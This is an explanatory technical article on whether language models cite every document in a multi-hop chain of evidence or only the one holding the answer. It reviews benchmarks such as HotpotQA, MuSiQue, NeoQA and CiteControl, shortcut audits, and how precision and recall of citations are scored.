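# Do language models cite the whole chain of evidence or only the document that contains the answer?

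## What does it mean to cite a chain of evidence?

Language models that answer questions from supplied documents can cite them, usually by writing document numbers in square brackets after the answer. When a question needs facts from several documents in sequence, models often answer correctly and cite the document that contains the answer, but omit one that supplied an earlier step. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) found this across models from several developers. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) found that this gap in citation varies widely between models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited each of two needed lines at least 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the line with the answer in 65% of cases and the other line in 21%.

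Researchers call this kind of question multi-hop. The facts form a chain because the result of the first step determines what the second step is about.

### How a model cites its documents

A language model generates citations the same way it generates any other text. Before the model runs, other software collects documents, typically with a search engine, and pastes them into the prompt with a number in front of each. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The prompt also contains the question and an instruction to cite. The model then writes an answer followed by one or more of the numbers. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the list of numbers is complete or that it matches the documents that shaped the answer.

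Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) helped set the citation format in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They split their sources into 100-word passages, numbered the passages in the prompt and let the model attach up to three bracketed numbers to each sentence. Buchmann and Gurevych use much the same layout in their benchmark, CiteControl, where each question comes with about twenty documents. For most of the multi-hop questions, they instruct the model to answer in a single phrase, give no explanation and cite "all paragraphs that are needed to verify the answer". The prompt includes a sample question about when the institute that owned *The Collegian* was founded, with the answer "1960 [5] [9]". The instruction and the sample make it fairly clear that the model should cite every document needed, even for a one-word answer.

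### The coup in Kinshasa

Buchmann and Gurevych illustrate the problem using a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. In the prompt, document [2] identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and document [4] reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. To find the date, one has to take the name Kinshasa from [2] and look for it in [4].

Document [4] is the answer document because it contains the date. Document [2] is an upstream document because it supplies an earlier link in the chain. Kinshasa is the bridge entity, which the upstream document identifies and the next document says something about. Documents [2] and [4] make up the evidence set, and every other document in the prompt is a distractor. Some papers number the documents backwards from the answer, so [4] is hop 0 and [2] is hop -1. In a chain of four documents, the first is hop -3.

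The two documents also differ in whether they contain the answer's wording. The string "28 March 2004" appears in [4], so [4] is explicit evidence. Implicit evidence is necessary but contains none of the answer's words, as with [2]. In a chain like this one, the upstream document is the implicit one, but implicit evidence need not be upstream. If the answer to a question is "yes", even a single document that answers it is usually implicit evidence, since the word "yes" is unlikely to be in it.

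The two documents needed to answer a question do not always form a chain. To work out how many days passed between two events, for example, a reader needs a date from each of two reports, but neither report leads to the other. Buchmann and Gurevych put such questions in a separate class, called intersection.

With the Kinshasa documents in the prompt, a response can end in one of three outcomes:

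| Answer | Documents cited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | any | response failure |
| 28 March 2004 | [2] [4] | citation success |
| 28 March 2004 | [3] [4] | citation failure |
| 28 March 2004 | [4] | citation failure |

Buchmann and Gurevych illustrate citation failure with a model that cites [3], a distractor, instead of the document about the capital. A simpler failure is when the model stops after citing [4]. Models make both errors in practice.

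No combination of the documents supports "1960", so once the model has given that answer, it makes no sense to ask whether its citations are complete. A benchmark that counted this response failure as a citation failure would make a model that is bad at answering look bad at citing. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore also measure citation on correctly answered questions alone, which changed the score by as much as 15 points for some models.

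A citation can also be missing because the document never reached the model. Banerjee and colleagues ran a standard similarity search over 609 news articles, using questions that each needed two to four facts. The ten best-matching chunks of text included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. For the other 81%, a model working from those chunks could not have cited the full set. CiteControl rules this out by putting the whole evidence set in every prompt, so any omission there comes from the model.

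### What the reader loses

Suppose the model answers "28 March 2004 [4]". A reader who opens document [4] will find that a coup took place in Kinshasa on that date, but cannot check that the date answers the question, because nothing in the cited evidence shows that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for attribution. A statement *s* is attributable to a set of sources *P* if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". A short answer must first be expanded into the full statement it stands for in context, which the paper calls its explicature. In one example, a system replies "25 years old" to a question about George Harrison. The evaluator must then test the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released.

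In the Kinshasa case, the explicature of "28 March 2004" is roughly "a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo on 28 March 2004". According to [4] alone, a coup took place in Kinshasa, and the listener also needs [2] to conclude that it took place in the capital. The definition allows for this because *P* may have several parts and the listener may reason across them.

When the model gives only the date, [4] appears to support everything it wrote, which hides the problem. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes the statement that carries a citation from the underlying claim. In that study, the passages that carried citations had a median length of four tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so much of the claim usually lies outside them.

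Checking documents one at a time can also reject every document in a chain. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, define attribution through a score for each pair of statement and source. Both documents fail such a test on the full Kinshasa claim, since neither establishes it alone. Worledge and colleagues suggest breaking a sentence into clauses and letting a different source support each one. That works well for an answer such as "Kinshasa, the capital, saw a coup on 28 March 2004", but less well when the whole answer is a date, because the clause about the capital is never written down.

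Leaving out a document matters less when readers already know what it says, and most people who would ask this question know that Kinshasa is the capital. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly, without assumptions beyond the text, but they also list cases where that is hard to do. In one, the source gives the running times of three films and the claim is about the total length of *The Lord of the Rings*. To accept the claim, the annotator has to know that those three films are the trilogy. The omission therefore matters little when the bridge entity is famous. It matters far more for the institute that owned *The Collegian*, because a document giving 1960 as the founding year of some institute doesn't help a reader who cannot tell whether it is the right institute.

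The omission also makes one kind of wrong answer hard to catch. A model that confused the DR Congo with the neighbouring Republic of the Congo, whose capital is Brazzaville, might return the date of a coup in Brazzaville and cite a document that contains that date word for word. This citation would look just as good as the one for Kinshasa, because the model left out the first link, where it made the mistake. A careful reader would have to either search through all the sources or discard an answer that may well be right, which are the two options Buchmann and Gurevych describe.

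### Supporting an answer and causing it

Whether a document supports an answer is a separate question from whether it caused the model to give that answer. Worledge and colleagues call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution compares the content of a source with the content of a statement, so the same sources would support the same sentence whichever model wrote it. Contributive attribution means finding the sources that led a particular model to its output, which depends on what the model would have produced without each source. Worledge and colleagues had training data in mind, but *ContextCite* (2024) applies the contributive idea to the documents in the prompt and scores each one by its importance to the response.

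A document can cause a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads the document and writes something false. The Kinshasa example is probably the reverse, with document [2] supporting the answer but not causing it. The name of the DR Congo's capital appears many times in any large model's training data, so deleting [2] might well leave the answer unchanged. A contributive method would then score [2] close to zero, even though the reader would need it just as much as before. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes more generally how knowledge stored in a model's weights can mask the observable influence of a passage in the prompt.

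The distinction affects how to read the instructions in these experiments. Buchmann and Gurevych ask for the paragraphs needed to verify the answer, which is a corroborative request. Banerjee and colleagues ask for all lines that the answer "is based on", which is closer to a contributive request. The second line in their two-line test states a piece of world knowledge, so a model that had learned it in training could leave that line out of its citations and arguably still have followed the prompt. This may partly explain the low figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5 cited the line almost every time.

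### Three ways to produce citations

Most systems cite as they write. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found citations placed directly after the claim in 62% of them. When the model writes the answer and the citation numbers together, as in the Kinshasa example, the method is called generative citation. Its advantage is that the model has every document available when it picks the numbers, though it may not use them well. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), which compares prompting with a constrained method and a post-hoc one, reports that models that were only prompted to cite tended to omit citations altogether on yes/no questions.

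A generative citation also does not prove that the model drew on the document. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases, such as an actor's name, for which Command-R+, a model trained to give cited answers, had already provided citations. They added each phrase to a document that did not otherwise support the claim and asked the question again. When the phrase recurred in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random text and 57% of the time if it was one the model had earlier marked as relevant but had not cited.

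In post-hoc citation, the system first writes an answer without references and then looks for documents that match it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Bommireddy et al., 2025) treats this as a real option for people building systems in fields such as healthcare and law. By design, a post-hoc citation gives no information about what caused the answer, though it can still be good corroboration.

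Post-hoc matching is particularly weak on chains of evidence. The version that Gao and colleagues tested cites only the passage that best matches each statement, so it can never cite both documents when a statement rests on two. Allowing more citations per statement would only partly help, because a search for "28 March 2004" gives no reason to return a document that contributes only the name of a capital. Adding the question, which mentions the DR Congo, to the query improves the chance of finding that document. Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's citations fully supported 74% of its sentences when it cited while writing and 27% with post-hoc matching. The citation method may not explain the whole gap, because in the post-hoc version the model also answered without seeing any documents.

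The remaining approach is to choose the evidence before writing anything. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), the system first selects passages, then writes from them and cites them. Its citations were far shorter than those of earlier methods and cut the time people spent on fact-checking by almost half. In the Kinshasa case, such a system would have to select both [2] and [4] at the start. If it missed [2], the omission would be visible before it wrote an answer.

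Some systems mix the approaches. Command-R+ predicts which documents it will cite, writes an answer without citations, and then rewrites it with them. Wallat and colleagues found that the final version often cited fewer documents than the model had predicted.

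## Which benchmarks record the whole chain, and do their questions need it?

To check whether a model has cited the whole chain, a researcher needs a list of the documents in that chain. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and NeoQA all include such lists. Each list records the route the dataset's builders intended, but other routes to the answer may exist. A model can answer some questions without the upstream document, which makes a missing citation harder to interpret.

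### How the four datasets mark their evidence

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), the oldest of the four, contains about 113,000 questions. Crowdworkers wrote each question to require the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, and marked the sentences that support the answer. In the version closest to a citation task, the model receives the two paragraphs mixed with eight distractors. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) reports that 70.4% of the training questions have exactly two marked sentences, which usually means one per paragraph. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, found the sentence labels too noisy for their experiments and used the paragraph labels instead.

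*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, whose 192,606 questions draw on Wikipedia text and on Wikidata, a database of facts. Each question comes with triples as well as supporting text. A triple is a fact written as a subject, a relation and an object. For a question about someone's paternal grandfather, one triple names the person's father and a second names the father's father. *ConRAG* (2026) describes 28 logical rules that merge two relations into one, such as "father's father" into "paternal grandfather", so that the question contains no hint of the person in between. The model again gets ten paragraphs, and two to four of them contain the evidence, according to *Locate Then Ask* (2022).

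*MuSiQue* (2021) introduced about 25,000 questions that take two to four steps to answer. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The annotation lists the steps in order as sub-questions, each with its answer and the one paragraph that supports it. It does not mark individual sentences, but it is the most useful of the four formats for citing whole documents because it shows the order of the supporting documents.

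The questions in *NeoQA* (2025) are about invented news events. A language model writes the stories by adding details to an outline, and is instructed to keep each new detail consistent with the existing ones. Buchmann and Gurevych use NeoQA and MuSiQue for the multi-document part of CiteControl. For each NeoQA question, they combine two articles that contain the needed information with 18 others from the same storyline, and the tested model picks one of six answers. Because the events are invented, the model cannot take the answer from its training data, but a random guess would still be right one time in six.

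Newer datasets also record chains. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends two-step MuSiQue questions to four steps, and annotators checked every sub-question in its 967-item test set. The steps are questions and answers rather than documents to cite, so Omanic is better suited to finding where the reasoning went wrong than to testing citations. *BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) requires an answer together with its evidence, which may be text, tables or figures in a long scientific paper. A language model filtered out questions with a one-step shortcut, but about 2% of the questions in the paper's ChatGPT results still had only one hop.

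### Building one MuSiQue question

One MuSiQue question asks what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. MuSiQue combines simple questions from five existing datasets, using questions that a single paragraph can answer. Two of these can be joined when the answer to the first is a named entity that the second mentions.

The first simple question is where Billy Giles died, and its answer is Belfast. The second is which part of the United Kingdom Belfast is in. It can follow the first because it mentions Belfast, and its answer is Northern Ireland. The third, about the currency of Northern Ireland, follows the second in the same way. The final question combines all three and leaves out Belfast and Northern Ireland: "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?"

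The annotated chain looks roughly like this:

| Position | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| hop -2 | Where did Billy Giles die? | Belfast |
| hop -1 | Which part of the United Kingdom is #1 in? | Northern Ireland |
| hop 0 | What is the currency of #2? | pound sterling |

The marks #1 and #2 stand for the answers to the first and second sub-questions. Each row has its own supporting paragraph, and a complete citation must include all three. A model that cites only the paragraph about the currency leaves out the place of death and the link from Belfast to Northern Ireland.

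Not all MuSiQue questions are straight chains. One asks when the first McDonald's opened in England, but describes McDonald's as the establishment that McDonaldization is named after and England as the country where Horndean is. Each description needs its own paragraph, and neither paragraph leads to the other. Both lead directly to the answer document, so both are hop -1 and there is no hop -2. In the training questions that *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) sampled, 437 of 512 three-step questions were straight chains, as were 274 of 512 four-step questions. A score for each hop position therefore combines results from straight and branching questions, especially for the longer questions.

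Longer chains are also less common. Of the 2,417 development questions, which CiteControl uses for testing, 1,252 have two steps, 760 have three and 405 have four.

### Comparison questions have no upstream document

About 80% of HotpotQA questions are bridge questions, in which one paragraph identifies the entity that the other describes, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023). The remaining 20% are comparisons, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The two dates of birth are in separate paragraphs, so the paragraph on Conan Doyle contains the answer, his name, but doesn't show that he was born before Lively.

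NeoQA's time-span questions are a purer example of the intersection class, because neither article contains the answer or leads to the other.

2WikiMultihopQA includes ordinary comparison questions and a mixed type called bridge comparison, which requires following two short chains and comparing the results. For instance, to compare the ages of two films' directors, one first has to find out who directed each film.

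An average over a whole dataset can hide the difference between comparisons and chains. A model that cites one of two documents gets the same recall on both, but only a chain has an earlier step that the model could have skipped while citing the answer. MuSiQue avoids this problem because all its questions are built from dependent steps. NeoQA results need to be split by question type.

### Solving HotpotQA with one paragraph

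Since the early days of HotpotQA, researchers have doubted whether questions need their annotated evidence. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could not combine paragraphs. It used BERT, a language model from 2018, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced a possible answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score.

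This model could not connect two paragraphs, yet it reached 67.1 F1, a measure that gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. The best system in the comparison scored 69.8, a surprisingly small difference.

One of their examples is a question about the former name of the animal that a reserve in the DR Congo was set up to protect. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that bonobos used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. The question is meant to require both. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

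Min and colleagues then ran a similar test with people. They gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with the answer document and the eight distractors, but without the upstream paragraph. These students scored 82.1 F1, compared with 87.4 for another group who saw all ten paragraphs. People could therefore also usually find the answer without the document that models tend to leave out of their citations.

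The team sorted another 100 bridge questions by hand to find out why. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example. Another 26 contained redundant information. One of these asks for the founder of Kaiser Ventures and adds that he was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so the description isn't needed to identify him. Eight questions needed only one step regardless of the distractors, and the team excluded the last four because their answers were faulty.

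Comparison questions more often needed both paragraphs. The single-paragraph model was close to chance on most of them, since one date of birth, for example, does not settle who is older. But Min and colleagues classified 17% of the comparisons as answerable from one paragraph. For example, reading about one of two writers can be enough to tell which was from England.

Better distractors were a weaker remedy than one might hope. When the team chose distractors specifically to fool their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining the model with distractors of the same kind raised the score to 60.1.

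### The DiRe test

The single-paragraph model showed that cheating was possible, but not how common it was in ordinary models. Trivedi and colleagues call this behaviour disconnected reasoning (DiRe) and designed a test for it that can be run on any model.

Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A model should use the year in the first fact to select the second. It could instead search separately for any fact about the start of the Cold War and any fact about a country becoming independent. If the context contains only one of each, the model gets the answer right and finds both supporting facts without comparing the years.

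For a question with two supporting facts, the test works as follows:

1. Remove the first fact from the context and record the model's answer, its confidence and the facts it selects as support.
2. Put the first fact back, remove the second and do the same.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers, and pool the selected facts.

The test never gives the model both facts together, so if the result is still correct, connecting them was unnecessary. When a question has more than two facts, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups (seven ways for four facts) and counts the result as cheating if any division succeeds.

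XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA answers. By this test, only 17.5 of those points came from reasoning that connected the facts. A much simpler, older model earned about as many points that way, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from reasoning without connecting the facts.

The result for supporting facts matters even more for citation. After training on the test's incomplete contexts, XLNet identified the two supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2, even though they never appeared together in its input. A complete set of citations on HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the chain, since it may have found each document by matching it to a different part of the question.

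The test's designers point out that a model that already knows one of the facts can make the right connection from memory after that fact is removed, and the test wrongly counts this as disconnected reasoning. This error matters much more for today's models than it did for XLNet.

### MuSiQue's filters and the REALHOP audit

The same four researchers built MuSiQue to make such shortcuts harder. Before joining two simple questions, they hid the mention of the first answer in the second question and checked whether a trained model could still answer the second question. In the Billy Giles example, this would mean asking for the currency of an unnamed place. If the model succeeded, they discarded the pair. They also chose distractors that resembled the evidence. A model limited to one step scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets.

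A filter like this only removes questions that the models of its time could answer by a shortcut. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the questions on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. It took questions that a model answered correctly with all the evidence, removed one piece of annotated evidence at a time and asked the model again. The Behavioral Necessity Rate is the share of a question's removals after which the model no longer answers correctly, averaged over questions. For example, a three-step question counts as one third if one of its three removals has this effect.

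The table gives averages for the three models, in percent:

| Dataset | Necessity rate | Accuracy with all evidence | Accuracy with other text removed | Accuracy with one piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |

Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference, so the losses come from the missing evidence. But they are small, and even on MuSiQue, answers stayed correct after nearly three in four removals. The losses were smaller still on 2WikiMultihopQA, although its builders had concluded from their own experiments that it "ensures multi-hop reasoning".

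These rates include cases where the answer document was removed. Upstream documents may be needed even less often, because removing one leaves the wording of the answer in place.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced the people and places with invented ones, split some facts across several sentences and added false trails that lead to a different answer. In their example, a man's son wrote a manuscript displayed in one museum, and his nephew wrote another held in a second museum. A model asked about the son's manuscript can no longer find the answer just by looking for a museum. The necessity rate rose to 94.4%, and the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence.

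A smaller experiment on 73 questions helps explain why the original rate was low. Invented names and rewritten evidence raised it from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding the false trails raised it to 91.3%. The first increase probably came largely from models no longer being able to answer from memory, though splitting the facts may have contributed. The second shows that MuSiQue also has weak distractors, the problem Min and colleagues found in HotpotQA.

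### When a missing citation is the dataset's fault

Tao and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "necessary". Evidence is conceptually necessary if the other documents do not establish the answer on their own. It is behaviorally necessary for a model if that model gets the answer wrong without it. Buchmann and Gurevych's instruction to cite whatever is needed to verify the answer concerns the first meaning.

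In the bonobo example, a reader needs the paragraph about the reserve to check that the reserve protects bonobos, even if the model found the answer without it by picking the only animal mentioned. Leaving that paragraph out is a citation failure, but it isn't good evidence that the model cannot trace a chain, because the model may have answered without following one.

Some HotpotQA questions don't require the reader to see a second document. One asks when the band Poison released an album, and a single sentence answers it completely. A scorer that requires two documents would mark a citation to that sentence as half complete, even though it is sufficient. The Kaiser Ventures question is less clear-cut, because the second paragraph confirms a description in the question, but the reader doesn't need that description to identify the founder. Low recall on questions like these is at least partly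 due to faulty labels.

The way MuSiQue joins questions makes this kind of labelling error less likely, so if a model doesn't cite an upstream document there, the omission will usually matter to the reader. It is still uncertain why the model left the document out. NeoQA rules out memory as an explanation, but Tao and colleagues did not include it in their audit, and a model might still find the right article or answer option without completing the first step.

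The rebuilt MuSiQue questions would be good for separating these explanations, because a correct answer to them nearly always depends on having the upstream documents. If models also left those documents uncited, it would be hard to blame the dataset. Tao and colleagues scored only the answers to these questions.

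## How are precision and recall scored when the evidence is a chain?

Researchers score citations in two main ways. Set-based scoring compares the documents a model cited with the evidence set that annotators marked. Entailment-based scoring uses a second model to judge whether the cited documents support what the first model wrote, so it needs no annotated list. The two methods mostly agree when a single document holds all the evidence, but on a chain they can give opposite results for the same citations, depending on how the first model words its answer.

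### Comparing citations with the annotated evidence

If $C$ is the set of documents that the model cited and $E$ is the evidence set, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|}$$

In the Kinshasa example, $E$ consists of document [2], which identifies Kinshasa as the capital of the DR Congo, and document [4], which reports the coup. A model that cites only [4] gets a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. If it cites the distractor [3] along with [4], both scores are 1/2.

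A model could get full recall simply by citing every document in the prompt. To prevent this, Buchmann and Gurevych use recall at *k*, which counts only the first *k* citations in the order the model wrote them. They set *k* to one more than the number of documents in the evidence set:

$$R@k = \frac{|\{c_1, \dots, c_k\} \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad k = |E| + 1$$

With two evidence documents, *k* is 3, so the citations "[3] [4] [2]" get full recall despite one wrong citation. The citations "[3] [1] [4] [2]" get only 1/2, because [2] comes fourth and only the first three count.

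Their main measure, filtered recall, averages this score over the set $A$ of questions that the model answered correctly:

$$R@k^{f} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i \in A} R@k_i, \qquad A = \{\, i : \text{answer score}_i > 0.7 \,\}$$

On NeoQA, the answer score is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. On MuSiQue, it is word-level F1, so an inexact answer can pass. For example, "March 2004" would score 0.8 and pass if the correct answer were "28 March 2004", while "28 March 2003" would score 0.67 and just fail. The filter is weaker for long answers, because a five-word answer with one wrong word also scores 0.8 and passes.

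Filtered recall can be hard to compare across models because each model has its own set $A$. Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest model on MuSiQue, answered 1.1% of the 2,417 questions correctly, so its filtered recall is based on only about 27 questions, probably easy ones. Buchmann and Gurevych also report unfiltered recall and the share of correct answers, and a fair comparison between a weak model and a strong one needs all three measures.

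A more basic weakness of set-based scoring is that the evidence set usually lists only one route to the answer. Suppose that document [7] also mentioned that Kinshasa is the capital. A model that cited [7] and [4] would give the reader everything needed, but its recall would be 1/2. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines this problem in long documents that repeat the same fact. Under one of its alternative rules, a piece of annotated evidence counts as recalled if the model cited it or if the other citations cover every fact it supports. The rule also accepts listed combinations of passages that establish a fact only when combined, which suits chains. Using this rule changed the order of about 11% of the pairs among the 65 better-scoring systems. Buchmann and Gurevych limit the problem on NeoQA by choosing distractors that do not contain the needed information.

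Matching document numbers also does not test whether the cited evidence entails the answer. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) uses the same kind of recall but warns of this limitation. It recommends adding an entailment test and a score for whether the citations follow the order of the chain.

The names of these measures can also be misleading. Saxena and colleagues define "recall" and "coverage" in almost the same words. Yet on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, they report 27% coverage and 94% "correctness", their term for the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If coverage were the same as recall, correctness could be at most about 43%.

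### Asking whether the citations support the sentence

Gao and colleagues had no annotated passages to compare with when they built their benchmark, ALCE, so they used an entailment model called TRUE. It outputs 1 if a premise entails a hypothesis and 0 if it does not. The model has 11 billion parameters and was trained on six datasets of inference and fact-checking examples.

Write $\phi(P, s)$ for the model's output when $P$ is the text of one or more documents and $s$ is a statement. For a statement $s$ with citations $C$, recall is

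$$\text{recall}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C, s) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To score precision, ALCE tests each citation $c$ separately. The citation is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the others can support it without $c$:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A citation gets a precision of 1 if its statement's recall is 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it gets 0. The final recall score is the average over statements, and the final precision score is the average over citations.

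Because of the first condition for irrelevance, two documents that each establish a claim both count as relevant, even though either would be enough. Gao and colleagues wanted this because people often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

The two methods also treat an incomplete chain differently. The MuSiQue question about the currency used where Billy Giles died has three evidence documents. A model that cites two of them gets a set-based recall of 2/3. If its answer states the whole claim, its entailment-based recall is 0, because the two documents do not establish that claim. Its precision is also 0, although both citations are correct. Low ALCE precision on a chain may therefore mean that the model left out a document rather than that it cited a useless one.

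Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their questions do not cover multi-hop reasoning, but others have applied their method to it. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used it on 240 questions from each of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, both of which have annotated evidence. The paper's description of precision leaves out the first condition, so two documents that each suffice would both count as irrelevant. The formula in its appendix contradicts this description by giving credit for citations that can be removed without loss, which is presumably a misprint.

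### Three wordings of one answer

Suppose the entailment model judges perfectly and uses no outside knowledge. The table shows the scores for three wordings of the Kinshasa answer, each citing first the answer document alone and then both documents.

| Answer | Cited | Set-based recall | Set-based precision | ALCE recall | ALCE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2004 | [4] | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
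| 28 March 2004 | [2] [4] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The coup in Kinshasa was on 28 March 2004 | [4] | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The coup in Kinshasa was on 28 March 2004 | [2] [4] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The coup in the capital of the DR Congo was on 28 March 2004 | [4] | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The coup in the capital of the DR Congo was on 28 March 2004 | [2] [4] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The set-based scores depend only on which documents are cited, so they are the same for every wording. The ALCE scores for the bare date are a guess, because a date alone is not a claim that can be true or false. The table assumes the entailment model accepts any document containing the date.

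Document [4] supports everything in the sentence about Kinshasa, so citing it alone earns a perfect score. Citing [2] as well lowers precision to 1/2. Document [2] counts as irrelevant because it doesn't mention a coup, so it can't support the sentence alone, and [4] still supports the sentence without it. A model that cites the whole chain therefore scores lower than one that leaves out the first document in the chain.

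By contrast, neither document alone supports the sentence about the capital. Removing either one leaves the sentence unsupported, so ALCE correctly counts both as relevant.

Neither a better entailment model nor a more lenient scheme that Gao and colleagues describe would change the scores for the Kinshasa sentence. In the lenient scheme, human judges can also say that a citation gives partial support. That scheme counts partial support only if no single citation supports the whole sentence, and here [4] does.

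Splitting sentences into smaller claims does not help either. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example in which one citation supports a whole sentence and another supports only part of it. ALCE counts the second as redundant, although it is reasonable. Checking each part separately fixes that example but not the Kinshasa one, because no part of the Kinshasa sentence is about which city is the capital.

Other scoring rules have trouble even with the sentence about the capital. *MAVIS* (2025) gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and its precision is the average score of the individual citations. If [2] and [4] each give partial support, citing both gets a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.5. ARGUE, a method that *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) describes, requires each cited document to support the full sentence, and neither [2] nor [4] does. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* scores subclaims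 instead, which works well when a sentence mentions both links. But the sentence about the capital never mentions Kinshasa, so it can't be split into one claim for each document.

### Evaluators that overlook a missing link

An entailment model is itself a language model, so it may have learned from its training data that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo. It may then classify [4] alone as enough support for the sentence about the capital. An answer that cited only [4] would get full marks despite omitting [2], while one that cited both documents would lose precision because [2] would be counted as unnecessary.

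The danger is greatest for famous bridge entities and smallest for invented ones, such as those in NeoQA. Tang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as an evaluator and told it to use no outside knowledge and to reject statements if any support was missing or only implied. On the multi-hop questions, GPT-4o gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost the same citation F1 as their entailment model did (58.3 and 58.6), but it gave Qwen2-57B about twice the entailment model's score (27.5 and 13.6). Tang and colleagues conclude that the two evaluators rank models consistently, but two evaluators that both overlook missing links could also produce similar rankings.

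Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested evaluators directly in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, using CAQA, a benchmark they built with about 161,000 examples. They took facts from Freebase, a public database, and used ChatGPT to turn them into text that an answer could cite. To create an incomplete citation for a chain, they deleted one of its facts at random. The evaluator saw the question, the answer and the cited text, and labeled the citation supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant.

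In one of their examples of partial support, the question is who plays Patrick in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. The answer is Heath Ledger, but the citation shows only that he stars in the film. An evaluator that knows the film could easily miss that the citation doesn't link him to the role of Patrick.

Without training, the best F1 on partially supportive citations was 0.52, from GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt. Evaluators often labelled these citations supportive, an error that would hide a missing upstream document. On 200 such cases, GPT-4 labelled 84% of the needed facts as supported, compared with 58% for human annotators.

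Hu and colleagues also scored the evaluators by type of evidence. The table gives F1 over all four labels. In it, "intersection" means several facts that share an entity, such as the university that two politicians both attended. CiteControl instead uses the word for questions like NeoQA's time-span questions.

| Evaluator | Single document | Chain | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
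| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5 (14B) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1 (70B) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B), trained on CAQA | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that evaluators usually do worse on complex evidence. That is clearly true of the GPT models, but several open models did about as well on chains as on single documents. These open models were weaker on unions, which combine independent facts from several citations. Training helped a great deal, but chains remained the hardest type of evidence for every trained evaluator.

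The trained evaluators did not transfer well. Vicuna-13B scored 0.93 overall on CAQA after training, but only 0.38 on 215 answers from ALCE that Hu and colleagues labelled by hand.

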